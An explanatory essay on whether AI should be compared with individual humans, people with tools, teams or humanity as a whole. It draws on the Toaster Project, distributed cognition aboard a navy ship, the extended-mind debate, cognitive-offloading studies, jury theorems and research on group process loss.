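# Human collective intelligence as a benchmark for machine intelligence

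## One person, a person with tools, and a society

Comparisons between artificial intelligence (AI) and human intelligence usually set a machine against one person, such as a doctor sitting an exam or a champion at a board game. But people rarely work alone and unaided. They use instruments and books, divide work among themselves, and build on what earlier generations found out. Human collective intelligence, the ability of groups to solve problems, is another possible benchmark for machines, and often a much more demanding one. A claim that AI has matched or passed "humans" can mean very different things depending on which benchmark it refers to.

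The British designer Thomas Thwaites's attempt to build an electric toaster from raw materials shows how large the gap between a person and a society can be. He began in 2008, as a student at the Royal College of Art in London, by taking apart the cheapest toaster he could find, which cost £3.94 at Argos. In *The Toaster Project*, Thwaites (2011) counted 157 parts, or 404 if he split every component as far as it would go. He also counted at least 38 materials, and thought a chemist might find more than a hundred. He cut the list to five: steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel. The work took nine months and 1,900 miles of travel around the United Kingdom, and cost £1,187.54, about three hundred times the shop price.

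The toaster Thwaites built barely worked. In *How I built a toaster* (2010), he told an audience that he had put 240 volts through uninsulated home-made wires, and that it toasted for "about five seconds" before the heating element melted. In *How to make a toaster*, the journalist Simon Usborne quotes him as saying it toasted for roughly half a second, with no trace of crispness on the bread.

Iron was his most instructive problem. Undergraduate metallurgy textbooks were useless to him because they are written for readers with a smelting plant. He turned instead to a sixteenth-century treatise and built a furnace from a chimney pot, a dustbin and a leaf blower, but the lump it produced shattered when he hammered it. He then found a patent for industrial microwave furnaces, tried the idea in a kitchen microwave, and got a piece of iron the size of a ten-pence coin. BP would not give him a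 jug of crude oil, so he melted discarded plastic instead, and he got nickel by melting Canadian coins from eBay. In a web post also called *The Toaster Project* (2010), he admitted that he had "cheated quite a lot", since the trains he took and the Wikipedia pages he read were other people's work too.

This supports only limited conclusions, because how much of society a task needs depends heavily on how the task is worded. Thwaites concedes that bread toasts perfectly well on a stick over a fire, so a lone person can make toast but not an electric toaster. Thwaites also lacked time as well as knowledge. In a comment under the post, he doubted that anyone could build a smartphone in one lifetime "even with perfect knowledge", and added, "Let alone a toaster." A brilliant machine with one pair of hands would also be limited by how much it could do in a day.

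### Six human comparators

The comparator, meaning the human side of a comparison with a machine, can be any of six things. Each one after the first can do something that the one above it in the table cannot.

| Comparator | What belongs to it | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| A lone person | One brain and body, with whatever that person has learned | Remember from school that steel comes from iron |
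| A person with tools | The same person with equipment, books and internet access | Turn iron ore into a coin-sized piece of iron |
| A team | A few people, or a few dozen, who work together directly | Transplant a heart, with one person operating, another keeping the patient anaesthetised and a third running the heart-lung machine |
| A research field or large organization | Thousands of people, most of whom never meet, with shared methods, money and archives | Bring up oil from under the North Sea by the tanker-load |
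| Humanity | Everyone alive, plus the records, machines and institutions that earlier generations left | Put a complete toaster on a shop shelf for £3.94 |
| Humanity using AI | The same, with AI systems among its tools | Prove that the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids, with an outside force added, can break down in finite time |

The term "lone person" means someone who works without outside help, as in an exam hall. Such a person still relies on what others have taught them, since even a castaway thinks in a language that other people made and remembers some schooling.

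Most working adults are better described as people with tools, but the boundary between a person with tools and a team can be unclear, because tools contain other people's work. Many engineers contributed to Thwaites's microwave, for example. A sensible test is whether other people are thinking about the problem while the work goes on. By that test, Thwaites was a person with tools when he used the microwave, and briefly part of a team when he asked Jan Cilliers, a professor of mineral processing at Imperial College London, how to make steel.

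Humanity as a benchmark also includes people who lived in the past. In his foreword to Thwaites's book, David Crowley quotes the philosopher Michel Serres, who describes a new car as a combination of solutions from very different periods, such as a wheel from neolithic times, a theory of heat engines almost two centuries old, and a part invented ten years ago. No one alive worked out all of these solutions, and car makers can use them without having to do so.

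The last row needs more care than the others. The Navier–Stokes proof came out of AI runs in 2026, but nobody can show that mathematicians without AI would never have found it. By contrast, one can say fairly exactly why a single surgeon would fail at a heart transplant. In *From AGI to ASI*, a study of how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list the proof among recent AI results. They also point out that human performance is a moving target, because better technology makes people more capable. In the extreme case, humans could match any machine at any task by building that machine and giving it the task. To rule this out, Genewein and colleagues limit the humans in their own comparison to the technology of 2010. Anyone who uses humanity with AI as a comparator has to make a similar choice about which AI the humans get, or the machine being tested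 could be on both sides of the comparison.

### What stands on the machine side

Four terms recur in these comparisons. A language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by carrying out complex tasks with little or no human supervision, using tools to take actions such as creating files or using the web. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans in virtually all domains, though definitions differ on whether "humans" means individuals or large groups of experts.

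The first two definitions follow the glossary that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) compiled for policymakers in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The glossary also distinguishes a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat interface, so that people can use them. This distinction matters because "the AI" in a headline may refer to three different things.

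The machine in the comparison may be one trained model, which is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts and that then determine how the model responds. The model does nothing until someone runs it. The machine may also be one running copy of the model, working on a particular job with its own record of what has happened so far. Or it may be many copies running at once, with tools and internet access, passing work to one another. Genewein and colleagues allow that a single superintelligence could consist of millions of such copies. A copy can include the original's memory as well as its weights, so once one copy has worked through a problem, an operator can make a thousand more with the same background, which no employer can do with an engineer.

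The software around a model can greatly change its results. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark measures how well an AI system learns to solve unfamiliar environments, taking into account how many actions it uses compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses, the software that determines which tools a model can use and what it remembers between requests. The Next Web, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, reported that the same weights scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other.

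The standard harness, as ARC Prize describes it, is a minimal interface that lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The other harness uses the model developer's own features for preserving reasoning between requests and compressing long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a further set-up in which the model could also write and run its own code. No single score is the real one, because the set-ups test different things, much as an exam without notes and an exam with a laptop do.

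The machine side needs as exact a description as the human side. One running copy of a model without tools roughly corresponds to a lone person, a copy with tools to a person with tools, and many copies together to a team or an organization. The match is loose, since even one copy without tools draws on far more text than anyone could read. Still, it helps identify unequal comparisons. If a model with web access outscores an exam candidate who wasn't allowed a phone, some of the difference is due to the web access.

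### Two claims that often run together

Writers who stress the social side of human intelligence tend to claim that humans achieve things collectively. They also tend to claim that a machine must therefore be compared with the collective, and that beating individuals counts for little.

The descriptive claim is well supported. The toaster illustrates it, and the book chapter *The Intelligent Society* describes the longer history, in which people first solved problems in close pairs, then learned to solve them with strangers, then improved their tools and found ways to store knowledge. The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and holds that most of human intelligence lies in civilization rather than in brains. A reader can reject this stronger claim and still accept that no individual could have made everything in an ordinary kitchen.

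Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) write in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that human intelligence is "social, embodied and collective", and that once this is taken seriously, the claim that AI is about to surpass it becomes "far less convincing". They also argue that AI systems process information in isolation, do not cooperate and have no bodies. They add that the training data covers only a small part of humanity, because around 80% of online content is in ten of the more than 7,000 languages that people speak.

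The argument depends on those reasons, and each needs its own support. The one about isolation already looks doubtful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes delegating tasks to other agents among the things an AI agent can do. At the end of the article, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also call the whole comparison a "category error". If that is right, a machine can't be compared with the collective any more than with a person, and there is no basis for saying that AI falls short of either.

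*Rethinking intelligence* (2025), an essay from NEXT Conference, starts from the same premise, that human intelligence is already collective, but reaches the opposite verdict. It concludes that language models already amount to a superintelligence because they have learned from the output of so many people and have more breadth than any single person. This comparison again uses an individual as the benchmark. Since the two pieces share a premise, their disagreement must come from something else.

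The fact that a person's abilities depend on inherited knowledge does not by itself show that we should measure the society instead of the person. The Royal College of Art assessed Thwaites for his toaster, although he could not have made it without the mining industry, Professor Cilliers and the inventors of the microwave oven. It assessed him rather than them because it wanted to know what one student could do with the help available to him. The machine depends on the same inheritance, since it learned from human writing and runs on hardware that human industry built. If inherited knowledge disqualifies the individual person as a unit of comparison, it is hard to see why it does not also disqualify the individual model.

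The right human comparator depends on the question being asked. Casper and colleagues define validity as how well a test measures what it claims to measure, and on that definition no comparator is valid for every purpose. A company deciding whether to give a designer's work to an AI agent needs to know how the agent compares with a designer who has the usual software. Humanity's combined talent for design doesn't bear on that decision. Similarly, for many open research problems, a machine only has to find a solution before the people already working on the problem, who may number a few dozen.

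Other questions do require a comparison with the collective. Suppose someone claims that a group of AI agents could keep itself going without people, making its own chips and generating its own power. No individual engineer can do this, and only a very large part of humanity has ever managed it. Beating individual engineers, however many, would therefore provide only a small part of the evidence needed to establish the claim.

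## How tools and records do part of the thinking

A small group of people with the right instruments can do things that none of them does alone. In the 1980s, Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist, studied one such group, the navigation team on a US Navy ship. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treats the team as a single computing system. It is the best-known work in distributed cognition, a field that studies thinking as the joint work of people, instruments and procedures.

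### Fixing a ship's position

On the open sea one person usually navigates alone. When a ship enters or leaves port, according to Hutchins (1993), in *Learning to navigate*, the computation can become too much for any individual, and a team takes over. On the helicopter carrier that Hutchins called the *Palau* (not its real name), the team had up to ten members and usually fixed the ship's position every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe the cycle:

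1. A member of the team announces over the intercom that it is time to take bearings.
2. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, find three landmarks that the team has already picked out. Each looks through a sight with a compass scale and reads off the bearing, which is the landmark's direction in degrees clockwise from north.
3. They report the numbers over the intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
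4. The plotter sets each number on a one-armed protractor, lays it on the chart so that the arm passes through the landmark's symbol, and draws a pencil line. The ship must be somewhere on that line.
5. The three lines cross at, or close to, the ship's position. Meanwhile another sailor measures the depth of the water.

Drawing on the chart replaces most of the geometric calculation. Suppose a lighthouse bears 090 degrees, or due east, from the ship. The ship must then lie on a line running due west from the lighthouse. If a water tower bears 000 degrees, or due north, the ship must also lie on a line running due south from the tower, so it is where the two lines cross. Someone with only the bearings would need the coordinates of both landmarks and would have to solve two equations to find that point. The plotter can find it by drawing the two lines, because surveyors have already put the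 landmarks in the right places on the chart.

No member of the crew carries out the whole computation. Seifert and Hutchins point out in *Learning from Error* that, for the sailor at the sight, a bearing may be no more than three digits on a scale. The plotter has to turn those digits back into a direction. The navigator knows everyone's job from experience but works mainly from the chart and the log. Keller and Bazerman's symposium stresses that nobody is aware of everything going on at once.

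The team is also more accurate than its members. Any two lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere, so two bearings can't reveal a mistake. With three, a wrong bearing produces a large triangle instead of a small one. Seifert and Hutchins observed surprisingly many errors on the ships they studied, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of them. This is partly because sailors start by taking bearings and later move up to plotting, so the person who receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong. Testing a single bearing taker would therefore underestimate how accurately the team can locate the ship.

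Still, the need for a team comes more from the method and the safety margin than from the problem itself. *The American Practical Navigator*, a manual covering military and civilian ships, notes that a civilian navigator must often take and plot the bearings alone. Micronesian navigators find their way between islands without charts, using the stars, the sun and neighbouring islands. On ships with an approved electronic chart system, the manual describes position fixing as automatic, with the navigator monitoring it. That system replaced the team's output without having to outperform any individual sailor at reading a compass scale.

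### The missing correction

Hutchins was also recording when a ship's main gyrocompass failed in a narrow channel. A gyrocompass points to true north, so the crew had been reading true bearings straight off the scale. Now they had to calculate them:

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

The compass heading is the ship's direction as its magnetic compass shows it. Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and variation for the difference between magnetic and true north. The relative bearing is the angle from the ship's bow to the landmark. With made-up values of 40, 3, 14 and 60 degrees, these add up to a true bearing of 117 degrees. If deviation is left out, the result is 114, and every other bearing on that heading will also be 3 degrees too small.

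The crew left deviation out of their calculations for 38 lines of position. Hutchins's *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* reconstructs what happened next from video. The plotter began nudging the protractor on the chart to see what would shrink the triangle formed by the lines. Each line needed to turn slightly clockwise, which on that tool means a larger number. If every bearing needed the same small addition, a term was probably missing from the sum.

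Hutchins counts the handling of the protractor as part of the reasoning. The video is good evidence that the chart and the tool revealed the pattern, though Hutchins concedes that the last step, from "all slightly larger" to "a missing term", can't be seen. *The American Practical Navigator* includes a similar method as a routine check before leaving the dock, in which the navigator shifts all the bearings by the same amount until the triangle closes. So the plotter may have partly rediscovered a method the profession had already written down.

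Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, claims that when a crew responded to a breakdown, the organization discovered the solution before any of its members did. He mostly means the new division of labour. Each sailor adjusted to what seemed to be required locally, and this produced a workable arrangement that nobody had designed. Critics of distributed cognition object that such language credits a crew and its equipment with a form of agency. One can drop the word "discovered" and keep the observation, since people sometimes settle into a good procedure before any of them could describe it.

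### How a choice of units replaces a calculation

Navigators constantly need to know their ship's speed. In his encyclopedia entry *Cognition, Distributed*, Hutchins gives the example of a ship that covers 1,500 yards in three minutes. Most readers would use pencil and paper to work out its speed, but an experienced navigator sees at once that it is 15 knots. The navigator knows that the speed in knots is the number of yards covered in three minutes divided by 100.

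The rule works because of the units. A knot is one nautical mile per hour, and a nautical mile is about 2,025 yards, which the rule treats as 2,000. Three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so a ship moving at one knot covers 2,000 ÷ 20 = 100 yards in that time. The navigator can therefore find the speed in knots by dropping two zeros from the distance in yards. The rounding causes little error, since the exact speed in the example is 14.8 knots. If the distance were in metres, the navigator would have to divide by 92.6, and if it were in yards over four minutes, by about 133. The team fixes the position every three minutes, so the distance between successive fixes on the chart is the one the rule needs.

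For other intervals, navigators have a nomogram, a printed sheet with three logarithmic scales for distance, time and speed. To find the speed of a ship that covers 4,000 yards in seven minutes, the navigator lays a straight edge across those two values and reads about 17 knots where the edge crosses the speed scale. Division becomes subtraction of lengths on logarithmic scales, and the straight edge does the subtracting. The navigator still has to line up the edge and read a scale, but can no longer make an algebra mistake.

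Hutchins concludes that tools change which abilities a task requires, rather than simply amplifying an ability the person already has. Someone who writes down a phone number and reads it back later has done a memory task by writing, keeping track of the paper and reading. This makes it hard to divide the credit between person and tool. A navigator using a nomogram does hardly any arithmetic, so one can't subtract the nomogram's share from the navigator's performance and call the rest the navigator's own arithmetic.

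The people who worked out the rule and the nomogram were not on the bridge. *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) describes culture as a process that "accumulates partial solutions to frequently encountered problems", and institutions such as navies store some of these solutions in their procedures. Designers can also discard such a solution without noticing. Hollan and colleagues report that airline pilots rarely think of airspeed as a number. Instead, they look at where the needle on a round dial is relative to the speeds that matter for the flight. When manufacturers replaced the dial with a moving digital tape, they removed the features pilots had been using. The Boeing 737-700 later included a digital copy of the old dial.

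### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that some of the tools that do part of our thinking are part of the mind. According to a note on the paper, Clark believed this more strongly than Chalmers did.

Clark and Chalmers use the example of the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to make them fit. Mentally rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the rotation button takes about a third of that. They suggest that we would happily call a brain implant part of the player's thinking if it rotated shapes as fast as the button does, and they ask why the location of the mechanism should matter.

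"The Extended Mind" argues that a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would readily count it as thinking were it inside the head. Others have named this the parity principle.

The main example in "The Extended Mind" concerns two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down anything he needs to know in a notebook he carries. He looks up the address there and sets off too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Otto's notebook plays the same part in his life that memory plays in Inga's, so by the same reasoning he believed it before he looked, and part of his belief was on paper.

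Clark and Chalmers apply this to Otto's notebook, but not to every book on a shelf, because he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking. They suggest, more tentatively, that he must also have consciously accepted what he wrote there at some point.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that the argument confuses coupling, in which a tool and a mind constantly affect each other, with the tool being part of the mind. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010), they joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also argue that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas ink marks have meaning only because people have agreed on what they stand for.

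Clark replies to the joke that no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either. The claim is about the whole system, which can think even if a given part does not. On meaning, he points out that people can picture in their heads a diagram whose symbols have meaning only by convention, and that they are surely thinking when they do.

Robert Rupert's objection in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) is more damaging because it draws on psychological findings about memory. For instance, people remember words better when they have produced the words themselves, and old associations interfere with new ones. Notebooks show neither effect. If science needs separate categories for Inga's memory and Otto's notebook, calling both "memory" adds little. Rupert thinks it is simpler to say that Otto relies heavily on something outside his mind. Clark replies that this standard is too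 strict, because a Martian whose memory lacked these quirks would still remember things. For Clark, what matters is the rough role that stored information plays in guiding action.

That reply leaves the thesis possible but doesn't establish it. The dispute is about how rough the role may be, and the parity principle can't settle it because the principle also works in reverse. Someone who is sure that a notebook isn't memory could conclude that anything in the head that worked like a notebook wouldn't be memory either.

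### Whether the benchmark depends on the answer

Most comparisons between people and machines don't depend on whether a tool counts as part of the mind. When Otto uses his notebook to find the museum, anyone can record how often he gets there and how fast. The measurement is the same whether the notebook is part of his mind, which makes the result that of a lone person, or a separate tool that he uses. Similarly, an evaluator can report an AI model's scores with and without the notes it keeps between steps, and leave open whether the notes are part of the model.

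Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, holds that distributed cognition is a way of looking at all thinking, including what goes on in one brain, and that no experiment could prove or disprove it. If so, it can't show that a machine should be compared with the ship's crew rather than the single sailor, but it does give a reason to look at both.

Whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind matters to someone who cares about intelligence as a property of a mind rather than about results, because it determines what is being tested. It might also matter in law, if destroying the notebook were closer to injuring Otto than to damaging his property. An employer choosing between a person and an AI agent doesn't need to settle either question, but can still use Clark and Chalmers's conditions as a practical checklist. If a worker will have a tool at hand every day and will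 rely on it without checking, a test without the tool does not match the job.

### What happens when the tool goes away

Testing people without a tool measures how much they have come to depend on it. Korth (2025), in *Tool evolution as a prerequisite for consciousness*, draws the strong conclusion from the idea of the extended mind that removing the external part makes the thinking collapse, as if part of the brain had gone. Psychologists have measured milder effects in research on cognitive offloading, which means using physical actions, such as writing a note, to reduce the mental demands of a task.

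In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner had people type trivia into a computer. Those who expected the computer to erase the entries later recalled more of them than those who expected it to save them. A replication project later failed to reproduce another experiment from the paper, on whether hard questions make people think of computers, so the paper's broader claim about the internet is less certain. Saving information can also help memory. In *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone found that people who saved one file before studying a second remembered more of the second, provided they could rely on the save.

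AI assistants can take over problem-solving as well as remembering. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chat assistant built on GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the assistant. Students who used a second version, which gave hints, prepared with teachers, instead of answers, did 127% better on the practice problems and about as well on the exam as students who had no AI.

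Adults learning a new skill show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. The developers who used an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others.

Both trials concern people who were still learning. Whether experts lose skills they already have is harder to establish. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of patients before the clinics got the system and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was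 observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of the drop.

Clark is more hopeful in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He compares current fears about AI with Plato's worry that writing would ruin memory, and argues that they assume the mind is confined to the brain, so any outside help must replace our own thinking. But he thinks people will need to get better at judging when to trust AI. One of his examples is the board game Go, in which human players began to make more original moves after AI programs had overtaken them. Professionals train with these programs and keep the benefit in matches, where they play without them.

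The Go players and the Turkish students make it harder to treat a person working alone as a fixed point of comparison. People who have trained with an assistant and then lose it don't perform as they would have without that training. They may do better or worse, depending on how they used the assistant.

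## When a group judges better than its members

The navigation team on the *Palau* split one computation among people with different jobs. Groups can also gain when every member does the same job, because people's mistakes partly cancel out. In *Vox Populi* (1907), the statistician Francis Galton examined 787 guesses of how much an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, made in a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, and the dressed ox weighed 1,198.

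### Voting on a yes-or-no question

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out how majority voting affects accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement of his theorem. It assumes that voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct, that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority of an odd-numbered group then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

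Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, since any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. A majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For n voters, the same reasoning gives

P(majority right) = the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

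where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right. With p at 60%, this comes to about 75% for 11 voters and 98% for 101. On average about 61 of the 101 will be right, give or take five or so, and it takes an unusually bad draw to bring that number below 51.

The theorem also implies that adding voters makes a majority vote less accurate on questions that most people get wrong. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 of them will be right about 2% of the time.

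Adding voters can also make a group less accurate when they differ in skill. Suppose a juror who is right 90% of the time sits with two who are right 60% of the time. A majority vote of the three is right 79% of the time, so they would do better to let the best juror decide alone. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best way to weight such votes in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). By their rule, it would take six of the weaker jurors, all in agreement, to outweigh the strong one. But groups seldom know who their best juror is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any stand-in for competence, such as a university degree, might be misleading.

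### Averaging estimates

For numerical estimates, algebra shows that a group's average guess is at least as accurate as its typical guess. Suppose three people guess the number of sweets in a jar that holds 120, and their average guess is 100. That average is off by 20, so the individual guesses must be off by at least 20 on average.

| | Guess | Squared distance from the truth (120) | Squared distance from the average guess (100) |
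|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 2,500 | 900 |
| Ben | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| Chloe | 130 | 100 | 900 |
| Average | 100 | 1,000 | 600 |

The average guess misses by 20, so its squared error is 400, which is exactly 1,000 − 600. This holds for any set of guesses:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

Here diversity means the average squared distance of the guesses from their average. The identity holds because each person's error is the sum of two differences, one between the guess and the crowd's average and the other between that average and the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged over everyone, the cross term disappears, because differences from an average add up to zero. The average individual squared error therefore equals diversity plus the crowd's squared error. The social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem in *The Difference*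 (2007).

Since diversity can't be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error. But it can easily be larger than that of the best member, here Chloe, who missed by only 10.

Disagreement helps a group only if it adds more to diversity than to the average individual error, so the identity doesn't imply that groups should seek out more of it. If Ana had guessed 40 instead of 70, diversity would have risen from 600 to 1,400, but the average individual error would have risen even more, from 1,000 to 2,300. The crowd's squared error would therefore have gone up from 400 to 900.

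### Why a large crowd may be worth only four people

The identity describes guesses that people have already made. How much a larger crowd would help depends on the correlation between errors, meaning how far people tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same occasions. Let s² be the variance of one person's error, which measures how widely it scatters around zero, and let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of the average of n estimates is then

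s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

The formula comes from adding n variances of s² and n(n − 1) shared terms of r × s², one for each ordered pair of people, and dividing the total by n². As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero, but the first part, r, stays the same.

With r = 0, the variance is s²/n, so four independent people reduce it to s²/4. With r = 0.25, the variance always stays above s²/4, so no crowd with that correlation, however large, matches four independent people. Ten such people are equivalent to about three independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 3.9. If one person's guess is typically off by 20, the average of a hundred independent guesses is typically off by 2, but with r = 0.25 it is typically off by about 10.

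Errors can correlate even if people never talk to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that a secret ballot makes votes independent. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and if a witness lied convincingly, many of the jurors will be wrong together. The crew that left deviation out of its sums had the same problem. A hundred more bearings of the same landmark would have averaged out small slips in reading the scale, but in the earlier example every bearing would still have been 3 degrees too small.

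Shared evidence also limits what a jury can achieve. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten the evidence points the right way and each juror is right 62.5% of the time, while in the tenth case it misleads and each is right only 37.5% of the time. Overall, each juror is right 60% of the time, as in Condorcet's calculation. But a very large jury will get nearly every case with good evidence right and nearly every case with misleading evidence wrong, so it will be right about 90% of the time. A jury of 101 already comes close to that figure, and a million jurors would do hardly any better. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a general theorem of this kind, in which large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

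Talking can make people's errors more similar. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as crime figures, and let some of them see the others' answers before revising their own. Those students' estimates moved closer together, but the groups did not become more accurate. However, sharing evidence can also make each person better informed, and a jury that never deliberated would lose that benefit. Forecasting teams and prediction markets face the same trade-off.

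### Different methods instead of different guesses

Lu Hong and Scott Page claim in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004) that variety in how people search for solutions can matter more than individual ability.

The simulation uses a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Simulated problem solvers search for a position with a high value, and each has three step lengths that it tries in order. For example, a solver at position 10 with step lengths 3, 7 and 12 first checks position 13 and moves there if the value is higher. If not, it tries 17 and then 22. It stops when none of its three steps leads to a higher value. In a group, the next member then continues from that position, and the search ends when no member can find a higher value.

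Hong and Page ranked every possible method by how well it did alone, then compared the ten best with ten chosen at random. With step lengths of up to 12, the random ten reached an average value of about 94.5 and the ten best about 92.6. The best methods tended to share step lengths, so when one got stuck, the others often did too.

They also proved that, given a large enough population to choose from, a large enough random group of solvers will almost surely outperform an equally large group of the best individual solvers. The theorem assumes, among other things, that no single solver always finds the best answer, and that for every answer short of the best, at least one solver can improve on it.

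The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this result in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She gave a counterexample to the theorem as published and showed that adding an assumption repairs it. Her more important objection is that the repaired theorem is nearly trivial. There are only finitely many kinds of solver, so a large enough random group contains all of them, including the best. The population is also so large that the group of the "ablest" consists entirely of copies of the single best solver, which all get stuck in the same places. The theorem therefore compares every available method, working together, with one method repeated many times.

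Thompson is right about the theorem, which gives no reason to expect a varied group of amateurs to beat a group of experts who don't all think alike. The simulation is harder to dismiss, since its groups had only ten members and the best ten were not copies of one another. But its result depends on an unusual kind of problem, in which neighbouring positions have unrelated values, so a method that does well on one ring has little advantage on the next. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues made the values vary more smoothly, so that skill on one problem carried over to similar ones. They found that groups of the best problem-solvers could then do better than random groups. Most professional work resembles this smoother version, because experience with past cases helps with new ones.

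### What groups lose by working together

The models so far assume that a group makes full use of what its members know and can do. In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner defined a group's actual productivity as its potential productivity minus process loss, his term for the shortfall caused by poor coordination or weak motivation.

Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins separated these two causes in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979). They asked students to shout as loudly as they could. In groups of six, each student produced on average 36% of the sound they produced alone. The researchers then had students shout alone while wearing blindfolds and headphones, but told them that five others were shouting too. These students produced 74% of the sound they produced when they knew they were alone. They had nobody to coordinate with, so the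 drop from 100% to 74% must have come from reduced effort. The further drop to 36% in real groups came mostly from poor coordination.

Waiting for a turn to speak can reduce the number of ideas a group produces. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe reported in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1987) that four people brainstorming together produced roughly half as many different ideas as four people working separately. In one of their experiments, participants sat in separate rooms, and a light showed when someone else was speaking. Those who had to stay silent while the light was on produced far fewer ideas than those who could ignore it. People apparently forget ideas, or give up on them, while they wait to speak.

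Groups may also fail to discuss what only one member knows. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus gave four-person groups descriptions of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the strongest candidate. When they divided the favourable facts about that candidate among the members, so that each group still had all of them, no more than about a quarter of the groups did, and members mostly discussed information they all already had.

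In *Group Versus Individual Performance* (1982), Gayle Hill reviewed several decades of experiments comparing groups with individuals and concluded that groups generally do better than their average member but often worse than their best.

Some of the groups' advantage over individuals requires no cooperation. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists several early experiments that groups mostly won, including one from 1932 in which groups of four solved reasoning puzzles much more often than people working alone. But if one person in four can solve a puzzle, 68% of randomly chosen groups of four will include someone who can. Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon pointed out in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (1955) that researchers should subtract this effect before crediting the discussion. In another of the early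 experiments, from 1938, groups did better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them.

The total effort a group uses also matters. In a 1952 experiment by Donald Taylor and William Faust based on the game of twenty questions, groups needed fewer questions and less time than individuals, but more person-minutes per problem (the time taken multiplied by the number of people working). *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes comparing groups of AI agents with a single agent that has the same total budget.

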